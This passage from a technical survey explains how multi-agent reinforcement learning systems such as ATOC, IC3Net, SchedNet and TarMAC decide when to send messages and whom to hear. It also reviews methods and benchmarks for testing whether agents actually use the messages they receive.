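The game also suits averaging unusually well because every message is relevant and the right answer is a count. The experiment therefore does not test whether an agent can find one important message among many. Results from other tasks are mixed. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compares averaging with attention in StarCraft battles where agents can relay messages through teammates. Attention did better throughout in the hardest battle, six units against eight. In two others, averaging did about as well when agents could relay messages many times, but attention did better when they could send them only once.

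### Which limits a better design could remove

The width of a summed vector sets a mathematical limit on what it can carry. Once teammates hold more independent information than the vector has room for, some functions of that information are impossible to recover with any encoder or training method. This affects an agent only if its decision depends on many details about many teammates. A car that needs only a count, an average or the distance to the nearest car can manage with a few values in a team of any size. The signal-to-noise ratio of 1/(N − 2) is also mathematical, but it holds only if irrelevant teammates send as strongly as relevant ones, which agents can learn to avoid.

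A radio channel or a running sum can keep message traffic proportional to the number of agents, N. The loss of counts is also easy to repair. Designers can also train the encoding directly to preserve its inputs. In *Permutation-Invariant Set Autoencoders with Fixed-Size Embeddings for Multi-Agent Learning*, Kortvelesy, Morad and Prorok (2023) trained a network to compress a set of variable size into a fixed-length vector and reconstruct it, with much smaller errors than earlier methods. This helps when the vector is wide enough to hold the inputs but ordinary training has not found a good encoding.

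The low scores with 24 agents result from training, as does attention's failure to match a simple average. Repeated content is only partly a training problem, because the agents' observations overlap whatever their design, but agents can learn to leave out what their teammates already know. Zhang and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for large teams whose members need different details from different teammates. The experiments with averaged hidden states described so far involve at most 24 communicating agents, and none varies the number of irrelevant senders while keeping the rest of the task the same.

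## Choosing when to send and whom to hear (from 2018)

Agents can deal with too many messages by staying silent when they have nothing useful to report, or by giving more weight to the messages that concern them. Staying silent requires agents to learn when to speak, but it also reduces traffic. Weighting doesn't, because a receiver can judge a message only after it arrives. In systems from 2018 and early 2019, ATOC and IC3Net agents learn when to communicate, SchedNet limits the number of senders, and TarMAC weights messages on arrival.

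### ATOC: small groups that open when needed

Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, argued that agents in a large team cannot pick out the valuable information if everyone shares everything, so communication may even hinder learning. In their system, ATOC, agents share hidden states only within small groups of neighbours:

1. The first half of agent i's policy network turns its observation into a vector of 128 values, hᵢ = μ₁(oᵢ), which reflects both what the agent sees and what it is about to do.
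2. Every 15 steps, a small network called the attention unit computes from hᵢ the probability that communication would help. If the answer is yes, agent i opens a group.
3. The agent picks up to m of the agents it can see, nearest first. It prefers agents that nobody has picked yet, then members of other groups, then agents that have opened groups themselves. The group lasts for 15 steps.
4. A two-way LSTM runs through the members' vectors, much as BiCNet does through a whole team, and gives each member a merged vector h̃ᵢ.
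5. The second half of the policy network chooses the action, aᵢ = μ₂(hᵢ, h̃ᵢ). An agent outside every group acts on hᵢ alone.

An agent in two groups takes part in one and then the other, bringing the merged vector from the first into the second, so information can spread beyond a single group.

Despite its name, the attention unit does not weight messages. Wittner describes it as a self-attention layer, but Jiang and Lu used a plain two-layer network with a yes-or-no output. To train it, they ask the critic what communication was worth. For a group G, let aⱼ be the action that member j chose after communicating and āⱼ the action it would have chosen alone. The estimated gain is

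ΔQ = (1/|G|) × sum over j in G of [Q(oⱼ, aⱼ) − Q(oⱼ, āⱼ)].

At the end of an episode, the algorithm rescales all the gains so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and trains the unit to output these numbers as probabilities. This gives the unit feedback on every group it opened, without waiting for a reward that may come much later.

Rescaling turns gains of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 into targets of 0, 0.5 and 1, so training discourages communication in the first group even though it helped. If every group in an episode did harm, the least harmful one would still get a target of 1. The unit therefore learns which situations benefit most from communication, but not whether the benefit outweighs any drawbacks.

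Jiang and Lu tested ATOC with 50 agents that had to spread out over 50 landmarks without colliding. Each agent saw only the three nearest agents and four landmarks, and its own reward was higher the closer it was to a landmark. They then ran the trained agents, without retraining, in teams of 100. The figures are averages over 30 test games:

| | ATOC | ATOC with its channel off | No communication | CommNet | BiCNet |
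|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, landmarks occupied | 92% | 40% | 22% | 12% | 16% |
| 50 agents, collisions | 13 | 47 | 32 | 59 | 51 |
| 100 agents, landmarks occupied | 89% | – | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 100 agents, collisions | 28 | – | 53 | 68 | 91 |

CommNet and BiCNet agents did worse than agents that could not communicate at all. Jiang and Lu attribute CommNet's result to averaging, which gives a distant agent as much influence as a neighbour heading for the same landmark. This is good evidence of crowding at a team size where it should matter. However, ATOC differs from CommNet in restricting messages to neighbours, merging them with an LSTM, and deciding when to communicate. The comparison does not include a version of CommNet that averages only over visible neighbours, which would have shown how much the decision itself contributes.

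The results differed in a second task, in which fifty agents with a shared reward had to push a ball 200 times as heavy as one of them to a target. On a normalised scale, ATOC scored 0.95, BiCNet 0.77, CommNet 0.71 and agents without communication 0.50, so here even CommNet's average over 50 agents was better than no communication. When Jiang and Lu switched off ATOC's channel after training, its score fell only to 0.86, so it kept four fifths of its advantage over agents without communication. Jiang and Lu suggest that communication had made training more stable, and that gradients from teammates had improved each agent's own policy.

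A group has at most m + 1 members, and an LSTM pass in both directions takes at most 2m transfers. N agents therefore need at most 2mN transfers per step, a limit that grows in proportion to N. Jiang and Lu show that groups form mainly where agents are crowded and landmarks are still free, but they do not count the messages saved. Overlapping groups have to take turns, which could cause long delays if many groups form a chain.

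### IC3Net: a gate for every sender

IC3Net, the system of Singh and colleagues, keeps CommNet's average and adds a gate to each sender. At each step, with e for the encoder and C for the matrix that acts on the average:

- gate: gᵢᵗ⁺¹ = f(hᵢᵗ), which is either 0 or 1
- hidden state: hᵢᵗ⁺¹ = LSTM(e(oᵢᵗ) + cᵢᵗ, hᵢᵗ)
- incoming vector: cᵢᵗ⁺¹ = C × (sum of gⱼᵗ⁺¹ hⱼᵗ⁺¹ over all j ≠ i) / (N − 1)

A closed gate replaces the agent's hidden state with zeros. Silent agents still count when the hidden states are averaged, as in CommNet, so if only one of ten agents sends, each of the others receives that agent's hidden state divided by nine, with no noise added.

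A yes-or-no choice is not differentiable, so IC3Net agents use a policy gradient to learn the gate, which controls when they send messages. They learn this by trial and error, as in RIAL. Gradients from the receivers still shape the content of the messages, as in DIAL.

Singh and colleagues also changed the reward, and this second change turned out to matter more. CommNet trains all agents on the team's average reward, whereas IC3Net trains each agent on its own. An agent can then tell more easily whether its own actions increased its reward, and the method also works when the agents' interests conflict.

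In the predator-prey game used by Singh and colleagues, predators with limited vision search a grid for a stationary prey. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, then earns a reward for each step after that. The reward is 0.05 in the mixed version, 0.05 times the number of predators at the prey in the cooperative version, and 0.05 divided by that number in the competitive version. In one experiment, the prey also had a gate and earned a reward for every step it remained undiscovered. It learned to stay silent in all versions. Competing predators rarely sent anything and stopped once they had reached the prey, while cooperating predators kept their gates open almost all the time.

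**Results by team size.** The agents without messages in this table trained on individual rewards, as IC3Net's did:

| Task | Agents | No messages | CommNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed predator-prey, steps needed, 5 × 5 grid | 3 | 16.5 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| The same, 10 × 10 | 5 | 28.1 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| The same, 20 × 20 | 10 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 52.4 |
| Traffic junction without vision, success, easy | up to 5 | 29.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
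| The same, medium | up to 10 | 3.4% | 54.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, hard | up to 20 | 35.0% | 50.2% | 72.4% |
| StarCraft search, success, 50 × 50 map | 10 | 35.4% | 9.2% | 64.2% |
| The same, 75 × 75 | 10 | 9.0% | 2.1% | 17.0% |
| StarCraft combat, 10 against 3, wins | 10 | 74.6% | 88.0% | 87.4% |

IC3Net's lead appears only in the larger settings, but the maps grew along with the teams. The smallest predator-prey game had 3 agents on 25 cells and the largest had 10 agents on 400, so the larger team also had to search much more ground. The StarCraft search results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points on the smaller map.

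The gate explains little of this lead. Singh and colleagues kept the gate open for the traffic junction, so the improvement from 54.3 to 89.3 percent cannot come from agents staying silent. On the largest predator-prey grid, agents with individual rewards needed 50.2 steps with permanently open gates, slightly fewer than the 52.4 with learned gates. In the cooperative version of that game, IC3Net did slightly better than CommNet with ten agents (an average reward of 21.1 against 20.0) and no better with five.

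Singh and colleagues suggest keeping the gate open in cooperative tasks, where agents almost always need to communicate and training is faster without the extra decision. In such a team, there is no direct penalty for sending an unnecessary message. The only reason to stay silent is that teammates might hear other messages more clearly, and the effect of this on the reward is hard to detect.

The absolute figures are also uncertain. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, could not reproduce the 52.4 steps on the largest grid, where IC3Net needed about 75 of the 80 steps allowed. On the 10 × 10 grid it needed 27.2 steps instead of 13.0. Kaman attributes the gap on the largest grid to unreported tuning.

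### A price on messages

Later experiments confirmed that a gate alone does not necessarily reduce traffic. In *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) tested IC3Net in fully cooperative tasks and found that its gate stayed effectively open, so every agent kept sending messages to every other agent.

*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) measured excess communication in a game where the ideal amount is obvious. Five agents choose among 20 actions at each of 20 steps, and one secret action earns a point. Only one agent knows which action that is, and it needs to tell the others only once, while the other four have no information to send.

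With an IC3Net gate, the secret-holder sent 64 of 76 possible messages on average, and the others 46. Vijay and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward for each open gate:

reward = R − λ × (number of messages sent).

With λ = 0.1, the secret-holder sent 6.5 messages and the others sent none. The receivers' average score fell from 18.1 to 17.1 out of 20, which is within the variation between runs.

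Penalizing agents for sending messages can stop them from learning to communicate. Messages have no meaning at the start of training, so agents can avoid the penalty by closing their gates, and then they never learn to send anything useful. Vijay and colleagues avoided this by applying the penalty in only half of the training episodes and telling the agents which kind of episode they were in. They also let receivers reuse the last message they had heard when no new one arrived.

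A smooth approximation of the gate, which lets gradients through, cut the secret-holder's messages further, to 3.4. But the receivers' score dropped to 12.7, so easier gradients did not produce a better gate in this game.

### Gates without trial and error (2026)

Agents can't reliably learn a gate by trial and error because many other decisions come between one message and the final reward. Two proposals from 2026 replace trial and error, one with labelled examples and the other with a fixed rule.

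Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam (2026), in *Early to Share, Late to Save*, studied two agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings and may each send only a few messages per episode. They first ran the agents without communication. When one agent chose wrongly and its partner chose correctly, they labelled the step as one where communication would have helped. They then used these labels to train the gate that decides when to communicate as an ordinary classifier, with the agent's hidden state and remaining message budget as inputs.

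With a budget of three messages, the gate opened on 83 percent of the first three steps and on about 1 percent of the next four. It also opened more often when the agent was confident of its next move. Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents do best when they align their hidden states early and then travel independently. However, an unlearned rule of sending at every step until the budget runs out aligned the hidden states slightly better than the learned gate (a gain of 0.078 against 0.072 on the paper's similarity measure).

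The messages also did not clearly improve navigation. In unfamiliar buildings, the main agent reached its goal in 8.9 percent of episodes with the gate and 8.7 percent without messages. In familiar buildings, the figures were 20.1 and 20.9 percent. One reason may be that the labels mark steps at which an agent needed to hear from its partner, but the gate trained on them makes that same agent send a message.

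**Disagreement between beliefs.** In August 2026, Kaman proposed that agents should communicate only when they disagree about the world. A small layer turns each agent's hidden state into a belief, a set of probabilities for K = 8 categories whose meaning nobody defines in advance:

bᵢ = softmax(f(hᵢ)).

Agent i communicates with agent j if their beliefs at the previous step were far enough apart,

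D(bᵢ ‖ bⱼ) = sum over k of bᵢ(k) × ln[bᵢ(k)/bⱼ(k)] > ε.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The threshold ε is fixed, so the gate needs no training.

Kaman tested teams of three, five and ten agents. With five predators on a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net did slightly better at every threshold. With ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid, the best of four thresholds, ε = 0.5, gave a success rate of 42 percent, compared with 31 percent for IC3Net, and an average of 73.8 steps, compared with 75.3. IC3Net still sent the fewest messages. In the three-agent game, the belief gate never closed, but the agents scored better than IC3Net's at thresholds of 1 and above. Something other than selective communication must therefore have helped them.

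The rule also has some difficulties of its own:

- **It needs communication to decide on communication.** An agent has to know its teammate's previous belief, which separate machines would have to send. Eight numbers are only a sixteenth of a 128-value hidden state, but every agent must send them at every step.
- **The divergence is not symmetric.** Suppose there are two categories. A predator that has found the prey has the belief (0.9, 0.1), and one that is still searching has (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is 0.37 from the first to the second and 0.51 in the other direction. If the rule governs sending, then at ε = 0.5 the searching predator sends to the successful one, but not the reverse.
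- **It starts with silence.** All beliefs are equal at the beginning of an episode, so the divergence is zero and the gate is closed. Kaman's text describes it as open at that point.

It is also unclear how training shapes the beliefs. In Kaman's equations they affect only the gate, and the gate passes no gradient back.

A softer alternative is to give the gate an input showing what share of the bandwidth budget has been used. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) does this and also compresses the messages. Without this input, performance fell by 4.8 percent.

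### SchedNet: a fixed number of senders

None of these penalties guarantees that a channel can carry all the messages sent at a busy moment. *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) introduced SchedNet, which is designed around the channel's limits. Only a few agents can transmit at once on a shared radio frequency, so SchedNet allows k broadcasts per step, however large the team.

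Each agent uses its current observation to compute a short message and a weight wᵢ that expresses how important the observation is. Under the rule Top(k), the k agents with the highest weights send their messages. Under Softmax(k), the system draws k agents at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of the weights. Every agent then chooses its action from its own observation and the selected agents' messages. Kim and colleagues note that agents can apply both rules without a central scheduler, using a method similar to the way Wi-Fi devices share a channel.

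Choosing the top k is not differentiable, but the weights are real numbers, so during training a central critic estimates Q(s, w₁, …, w_N), the future reward as a function of the state and all the weights. The gradient of Q shows whether a higher or lower weight would have been better for each agent. An IC3Net agent, by comparison, learns only from the reward that followed the choice it made.

In the main test, four predators hunted moving prey, and only one predator could send at each step. Agent 1 saw a 5 × 5 area and the others only 3 × 3. In a sample of 25 steps, agent 1 sent 14 times and the others three or four times each, so the weights favoured the agent with the best view. Top(1) performed 43 percent better than letting the agents take turns sending. In a navigation task with two agents, the gain was 32 percent.

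Softmax(1) did little better than taking turns in the predator game. The average weights were 0.74 for agent 1 and about 0.26 for each of the others. A softmax over these weights gives agent 1 only about 35 percent of the turns, compared with 14 of the 25 turns in the sample.

Agents also needed to train under the limit. DIAL agents that learned with an open channel and then had to take turns caught the prey more slowly than SchedNet agents. Teams in which every agent could send still did best.

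SchedNet's cap keeps traffic to at most k messages per step, but if many agents have something urgent to report, most must wait. Kim and colleagues tested at most four agents, so they could not show how serious this problem becomes in a large team.

### TarMAC: weights chosen on arrival

Letting agents stay silent does not help when every agent has information that one particular teammate needs. Das and colleagues addressed this case in *TarMAC*, short for targeted multi-agent communication.

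Each message has two parts, a signature kᵢ of 16 values, which describes whom the message concerns, and a content vector vᵢ of 32 values. Receiver j computes a query qⱼ, also of 16 values, from its own hidden state. It compares the query with every signature and averages the contents accordingly:

αⱼᵢ = softmax over i of (qⱼ · kᵢ / √d_k), cⱼ = sum of αⱼᵢ vᵢ over all i.

Here d_k is the length of the signature, and the dot product qⱼ · kᵢ is large when query and signature match. Each agent also receives its own message, so one that has reached its goal can attend mainly to itself. Backpropagation trains signatures, queries and contents together, without labels for who should listen to whom.

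**Three senders.** Take a map with four junctions and signatures of four values, one for each junction. A car approaching junction 1 has the query (4, 0, 0, 0). Ignoring the car's own message, and with √4 = 2, it computes these weights (the numbers are made up):

| Sender | Signature | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, at junction 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 8/2 = 4 | 0.867 |
| Car 2, between junctions 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4/2 = 2 | 0.117 |
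| Car 3, at junction 4 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0/2 = 0 | 0.016 |

Suppose the content is 1 if the sender is entering a junction and 0 otherwise. The receiver gets 0.867 if only car 1 is entering and 0.016 if only car 3 is. A plain average would be 0.333 in both cases, so the receiver could not tell a dangerous car from a harmless one.

As with any softmax, more senders dilute the weights: with 97 more cars like car 3, car 1's weight would fall to 0.34.

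In the first test, four agents searched an image for coloured shapes. When all four looked for red on a large image, they succeeded in 89.5 percent of episodes with either attention or averaging, and in 83.6 percent without messages. When they had different targets, they succeeded in 85.8 percent with attention, 82.4 percent with averaging and 69.1 percent without messages. Attention did better than averaging only when receivers needed different messages, and its lead was not much larger than the error margins. In a later test, a counting game where every message mattered equally, averaging did better than attention.

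On the hard traffic map with up to 20 cars and 3 × 3 vision, TarMAC succeeded in 84.6 percent of episodes with one round of communication and 97.1 percent with two. CommNet succeeded in 78.9 percent, and cars that did not communicate succeeded in 74.1 percent. The second round added more than attention did, but the comparison does not include averaging with one and two rounds separately, so it cannot show whether a second round would help as much without attention. Messages containing a single number worked almost as well as much longer ones, which suggests that getting the right message mattered more to the cars than the message's size.

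In simulated houses, four agents had to find a fireplace using first-person images. Replacing averaging with attention raised the success rate from 64.3 to 68.9 percent and cut the average search from 101 to 83 steps.

Gates and attention can also work together. TarMAC's softmax attention never gives a message a weight of exactly zero, so an agent always leaks a little information to its competitors. Das and colleagues added IC3Net's gate to stop this. In the mixed predator-prey game with ten agents, the combination needed 41.7 steps with one round of communication and 35.6 with two, compared with the published 52.4 for IC3Net. The advantage was much smaller with three and five agents.

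Vijay and colleagues had less success when they combined TarMAC with gates trained with a penalty for sending messages. The combination did worst of the designs they tried in the secret-action game, and they suspected that the softmax interferes with the gates. They got better results by scoring each message separately, so that one message's weight no longer depends on the others.

### What each method saves

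The methods save different things, and researchers have tested them at very different sizes:

| | Traffic per step with N agents | Pairs to compare | Largest team in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOC | at most 2mN transfers within groups | none | 50, and 100 without retraining |
| IC3Net | 0 to N broadcasts | none | 10 with a learned gate, 20 with an open one |
| SchedNet | at most k broadcasts | none | 4 |
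| TarMAC | N broadcasts | N² | 20 |
| Belief gate | N short beliefs, plus the messages | N(N − 1) | 10 |

Wittner considers the pairwise scores a substantial computational burden, in training and in use, that makes attention harder to scale. The burden is heavier in training. With 100 agents and signatures of 16 values, TarMAC needs 160,000 multiplications per step to compute the dot products. When the agents run on separate machines, each does only its own 1,600, and this share grows in proportion to the number of agents. A training computer has to do all 160,000 for every step of every simulated episode and keep the results for backpropagation.

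Another drawback is that TarMAC messages take effect one time step late, as Canesse and colleagues point out. Extra rounds of communication can make up for this delay, but each one adds as much traffic as the first.

When they reran the three older systems at equal bandwidth, none was consistently best. TarMAC was fastest on the medium predator-prey task, needing 17.9 steps against 20.1 for IC3Net and 24.8 for CommNet. On the medium traffic junction, IC3Net had the highest success rate at 80.6 percent, followed by CommNet at 77.0 and TarMAC at 71.0. With only four runs per system and large differences between runs, these results do not establish a ranking, but they give no reason to expect attention to work best on every task.

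Attention can also determine which links between agents to cut. Systems such as G2ANet and MAGIC learn a communication graph, so each agent exchanges messages with only some of its teammates and has fewer messages to compare.

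## Testing whether agents use the messages (from 2019)

Teams often score higher with a communication channel, but this does not prove that useful information passed through it. A channel adds weights to the receiver's network, and every extra round of communication adds computation. If the channel is differentiable, teammates' errors also help to train the sender. These side effects can be large: in the ball-pushing task, ATOC's agents kept most of their advantage with the channel switched off.

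### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. Positive listening means that at least one message makes the receiver behave differently than it would if it received only zeros. Agents that share hidden states meet the first condition almost automatically, because their networks compute the action from the same vector that they send, so only evidence of listening is informative for them.

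Lowe and colleagues studied both conditions in matrix communication games. In each round, two agents saw two payoff tables, which gave each agent's reward for every pair of actions. One agent sent a symbol, the other replied with a symbol, and then both acted at the same time. The symbols did not directly affect the rewards. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols, and their interests only partly overlapped. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for each round, which made the other agent's action harder to predict.

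Lowe and colleagues found that agents' messages can look meaningful even when they never reach another agent. They measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, in games of three sizes. It was 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 for agents with a working channel, compared with at most 0.02 for random messages. They also trained agents with a channel that replaced every message with a random symbol. The messages these agents tried to send had a speaker consistency of 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60. In the smallest game, their average reward was 1.42, against 1.43 for agents with a working channel.

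The correlation arose because the same hidden layers fed both the action and the message. To choose actions well, those layers had to separate situations that call for different actions, so even an untrained message output tends to produce different symbols in those situations. When the researchers left that output untrained, speaker consistency was still 0.17, 0.43 and 0.69. With separate networks for actions and messages, it fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02.

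The receivers had little reason to listen, because both agents saw both payoff tables. A network that predicted the other agent's action from the payoffs did about as well without the message as with it. The games therefore show that signalling can occur without listening, but not how often this happens when agents have private observations to share.

### Changing a message to see what the receiver does

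Suppose that car B obeys a traffic light that is green half the time. It sends a 1 when it is about to drive and a 0 when it is about to wait. Car A has to do the opposite of B. One version of A can see B's light, while another cannot and relies on the message:

| B's light | B's message | B's action | A sees the light: true message / flipped message | A cannot see the light: true message / flipped message |
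|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | drives | waits / waits | waits / drives |
| Red | 0 | waits | drives / drives | drives / waits |

The two versions of A behave identically in recordings of normal traffic. With either version, B's message has one bit of mutual information with B's action and one bit with A's action. A researcher can tell the versions apart only by flipping the message while leaving the light unchanged.

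The causal influence of communication, which Lowe and colleagues proposed, measures the effect of such changes. In each situation, the researcher tries every possible message m, reads off the receiver's probability π(a | o, m) for each action a given its observation o, and computes

sum over m and a of p(m) × π(a | o, m) × log₂[π(a | o, m) / p(a)],

where p(m) is the weight given to message m and p(a) is the average of π(a | o, m) over the messages. The final score is the average over many situations. With equal weights for 0 and 1, the car that sees the light scores zero bits and the car that relies on the message scores one. In the matrix games, the score was within 2 percent of its minimum in 89, 98 and 99.9 percent of test games, so most messages had almost no effect on the receiver. (The published minimum is the logarithm of the number of symbols, although the formula gives 0 when a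 message has no effect.)

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for listening. Whether this is true depends on the weight p(m) given to each message m. Lowe and colleagues set p(m) to the probability that the sender would send m in that situation. B always sends a 1 on green, so with their weights even the car that relies entirely on the message scores zero. To avoid this, the test has to include messages that the sender would not have sent.

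An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools all episodes and computes the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action. Lowe and colleagues point out that it can miss a receiver whose response to the same message depends on the situation. The measure also gives one bit for a car that ignores the message in the traffic-light example, although they count a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening.

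*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds stricter definitions. A message can also influence an agent without helping it. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a receiver that would have chosen the best action from its own history, but a misleading message led it to choose a different one. Such a message has a strong influence and lowers the reward, so researchers also need tests that measure the score.

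### Interfering with messages after training

The simplest of these tests sets every message to zero in a trained team. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) did this on a 6 × 6 grid. Success fell from 89.4 to 88.6 percent when agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.9 to 30.3 percent when they could see only part of it. The paper concludes that the agents actively used their messages, but a drop of 0.8 points is weak evidence. The test would need about 12,000 episodes with messages and as many without for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

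A large drop can also be misleading. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on unfamiliar input, such as a row of zeros, even if the messages it normally receives contain nothing useful.

Silencing agents one at a time creates the opposite problem. Zuo and colleagues note that if two agents send the same fact, the team loses nothing when only one of them is silenced. In a large team with many redundant messages, each message might look worthless when tested alone, even though the team depends on them together.

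Shuffling keeps the inputs more familiar, because the receiver still gets real messages, but the wrong ones. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) swaps messages between agents that plan paths around each other. In another test, neighbours repeatedly receive an agent's first intended move instead of its updated one, and performance falls to about the level reached when messages contain no intentions. This is good evidence that the agents rely on the updates and not just on receiving something in the right format. For a system such as CommNet, a researcher would have to take the messages from other episodes, because swapping senders within a large team barely changes the average message each agent receives.

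Researchers can also replace messages with random values. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this significantly reduced performance, though random values may be as unfamiliar to the network as zeros.

All these tests show what a trained network relies on, which may be more than the task requires. Zuo and colleagues found a clear case in Corridor, a StarCraft map where six units hold a narrow passage against 24. With MASIA, in which every agent sends messages to all the others, the win rate fell steeply once more than 20 to 30 percent of messages were lost. Yet agents trained without messages, using a method called MAPPO, won 77 percent of battles on the same map.

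### Training again without messages

Lowe and colleagues recommend testing whether a task requires messages by training each method from scratch with and without the channel. The two networks should be the same size, for example by keeping the message inputs and filling them with zeros or random symbols throughout training. But this also removes the gradients between agents, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of the gradients.

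A third team, which learns with messages but acts without them, can help to separate the two. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained agents that each control some joints of a simulated robot. The agents learned a simulator of their environment and practised in it, exchanging messages in both stages. In one version they never received messages when acting in the real environment:

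| Average reward (three runs) | With messages | Without messages when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2 agents | 1,836 ± 678 | 1,491 ± 80 |
| Four-legged robot, 4 agents | 1,574 ± 304 | 1,657 ± 162 |
| Two-legged robot, 2 agents | 2,527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1,303 |

Messages during execution made no clear difference for the four-legged robot. They appear to matter for the two-legged robot, though the runs without them varied enormously. Shmueli and Shperberg did not train a team entirely without messages, which they note would be needed to test whether the task requires them.

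### Changing what agents can see

None of these tests shows directly that messages tell an agent about parts of the environment it cannot see, since a useful message might contain only the sender's intention. Varying how much the agents can see is a more direct test. If messages make up for missing observations, they should help more when agents see less, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues found with CommNet's cars.

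Researchers can also measure what teammates' observations are worth by simply handing them over. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, compared agents that have only their own view with agents that receive every teammate's view in full. Between these extremes is their own system, in which an agent asks one teammate at a time for one item from its observation. They trained each version with a separate critic for every agent and again with a central critic:

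| Average reward | Critic | Own view only | HiComm | All teammates' views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (SMACv2, Protoss), 5 against 5 | separate | 14.5 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| The same | central | 14.8 | 16.7 | 17.4 |
| Football counterattack, 4 against 3 | separate | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| The same | central | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Simulated network attack | separate | 1,436 | 1,527 | 1,763 |
| The same | central | 990 | 1,941 | 2,110 |

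More information helped in every case. HiComm's messages consist of observations, so its gains are good evidence that communication widened what each agent could effectively observe. In the network attack, switching from separate critics to a central one without any messages lowered the reward by 446. This was a larger change than the 327 gained by adding all the teammates' views with separate critics. A system can therefore seem to benefit greatly from communication because its version without messages learned badly.

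### Which benchmarks need messages

Many results in this field come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity. On several maps, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations, because the battles unfold in nearly the same way every time. There were only four maps where they could not learn a good policy at all. Agents that can win a battle without observing it do not need to know what a teammate sees.

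Even where observations matter, SMAC gives agents little reason to communicate. Opposing units start close together, and every unit sees farther than it shoots, so a team can do well by moving into range and attacking whatever it sees. According to Ellis and colleagues, hidden information makes a task truly decentralised only if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's decision but that the other can't see or infer.

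Their revision, SMACv2, randomises the units and starting positions, and agents without observations no longer learn a good policy on any map. Agents therefore have to use their observations, but they don't necessarily have to communicate. Zhao and colleagues found that letting agents see all their teammates' views raised the reward by 18 to 25 percent on three SMACv2 tasks, so communication could help. But Zuo and colleagues found that other methods overtook theirs with longer training in ten-against-ten battles between Terran teams. They suggest that random starts favour methods without messages.

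Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. Teams did poorly under this rule, but on some maps they nearly solved the task when every agent could see the enemies in range. The gap appeared only after the researchers also removed the list of possible attacks that the game normally gives each agent. The variant shows that shared sightings would be valuable, but it has no message channel, so it doesn't test whether agents can learn to share them.

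*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) audited 37 scenarios from common benchmarks. Memory improved performance in only 16 of them. The paper also estimated whether one agent's history and current observation help predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own history reveals. They did in 26 scenarios, including 6 of 9 original SMAC maps and 2 of 3 maps in the style of SMACv2, so SMACv2's changes had not clearly increased the need for teammates' information.

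However, this second measure is hard to interpret. If an agent acts only on its own history, its action cannot depend on anything else once that history is known, so the exact value should be zero. Positive estimates probably arise because the method does not fully account for that history. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are biased and that they measure statistical dependence, not causes. Giving agents their teammates' views, as Zhao and colleagues did, is a better test.

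Other tasks require messages by design. In the phone booth maze of Lo and colleagues, only the sender knows which of two exits is correct. If both are equally likely and the receiver has one try, it cannot succeed more than half the time on average without a message. A success rate reliably above 50 percent shows that the receiver got information from the sender. In the speaker-listener task, the listener can learn its target only from the speaker's message. Most StarCraft maps have no such known limit for teams without messages, so a score alone is much weaker evidence that the agents use them.

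### Benefits that these tests can miss

A channel can be useful even if agents don't use it when they act. In *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026) note that a team can limit communication to training, for example to learn a better way of combining its members' information. Results on Corridor offer some support. After two million training steps, MAPPO had a win rate of only 42 percent. Zuo and colleagues' agents spent the same number of steps learning to fight with unrestricted messages, then learned to stop sending most of them. They ended with a win rate of 73 percent while sending about 1 percent of messages. The two methods differ in other ways, so the messages may not explain the faster start.

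Related training tasks can have a similar effect. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that also learned language during training performed better even when they never communicated.

An average can also obscure the effect of a few important messages. Suppose a team succeeds in 90 percent of episodes without messages, and in one episode in 50 a message turns certain failure into success. The success rate rises to 92 percent. With 500 test episodes each with and without messages, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the gain could easily be chance. If the researcher looks only at the episodes in which a teammate had vital information, messages raise the success rate from 0 to 100 percent.

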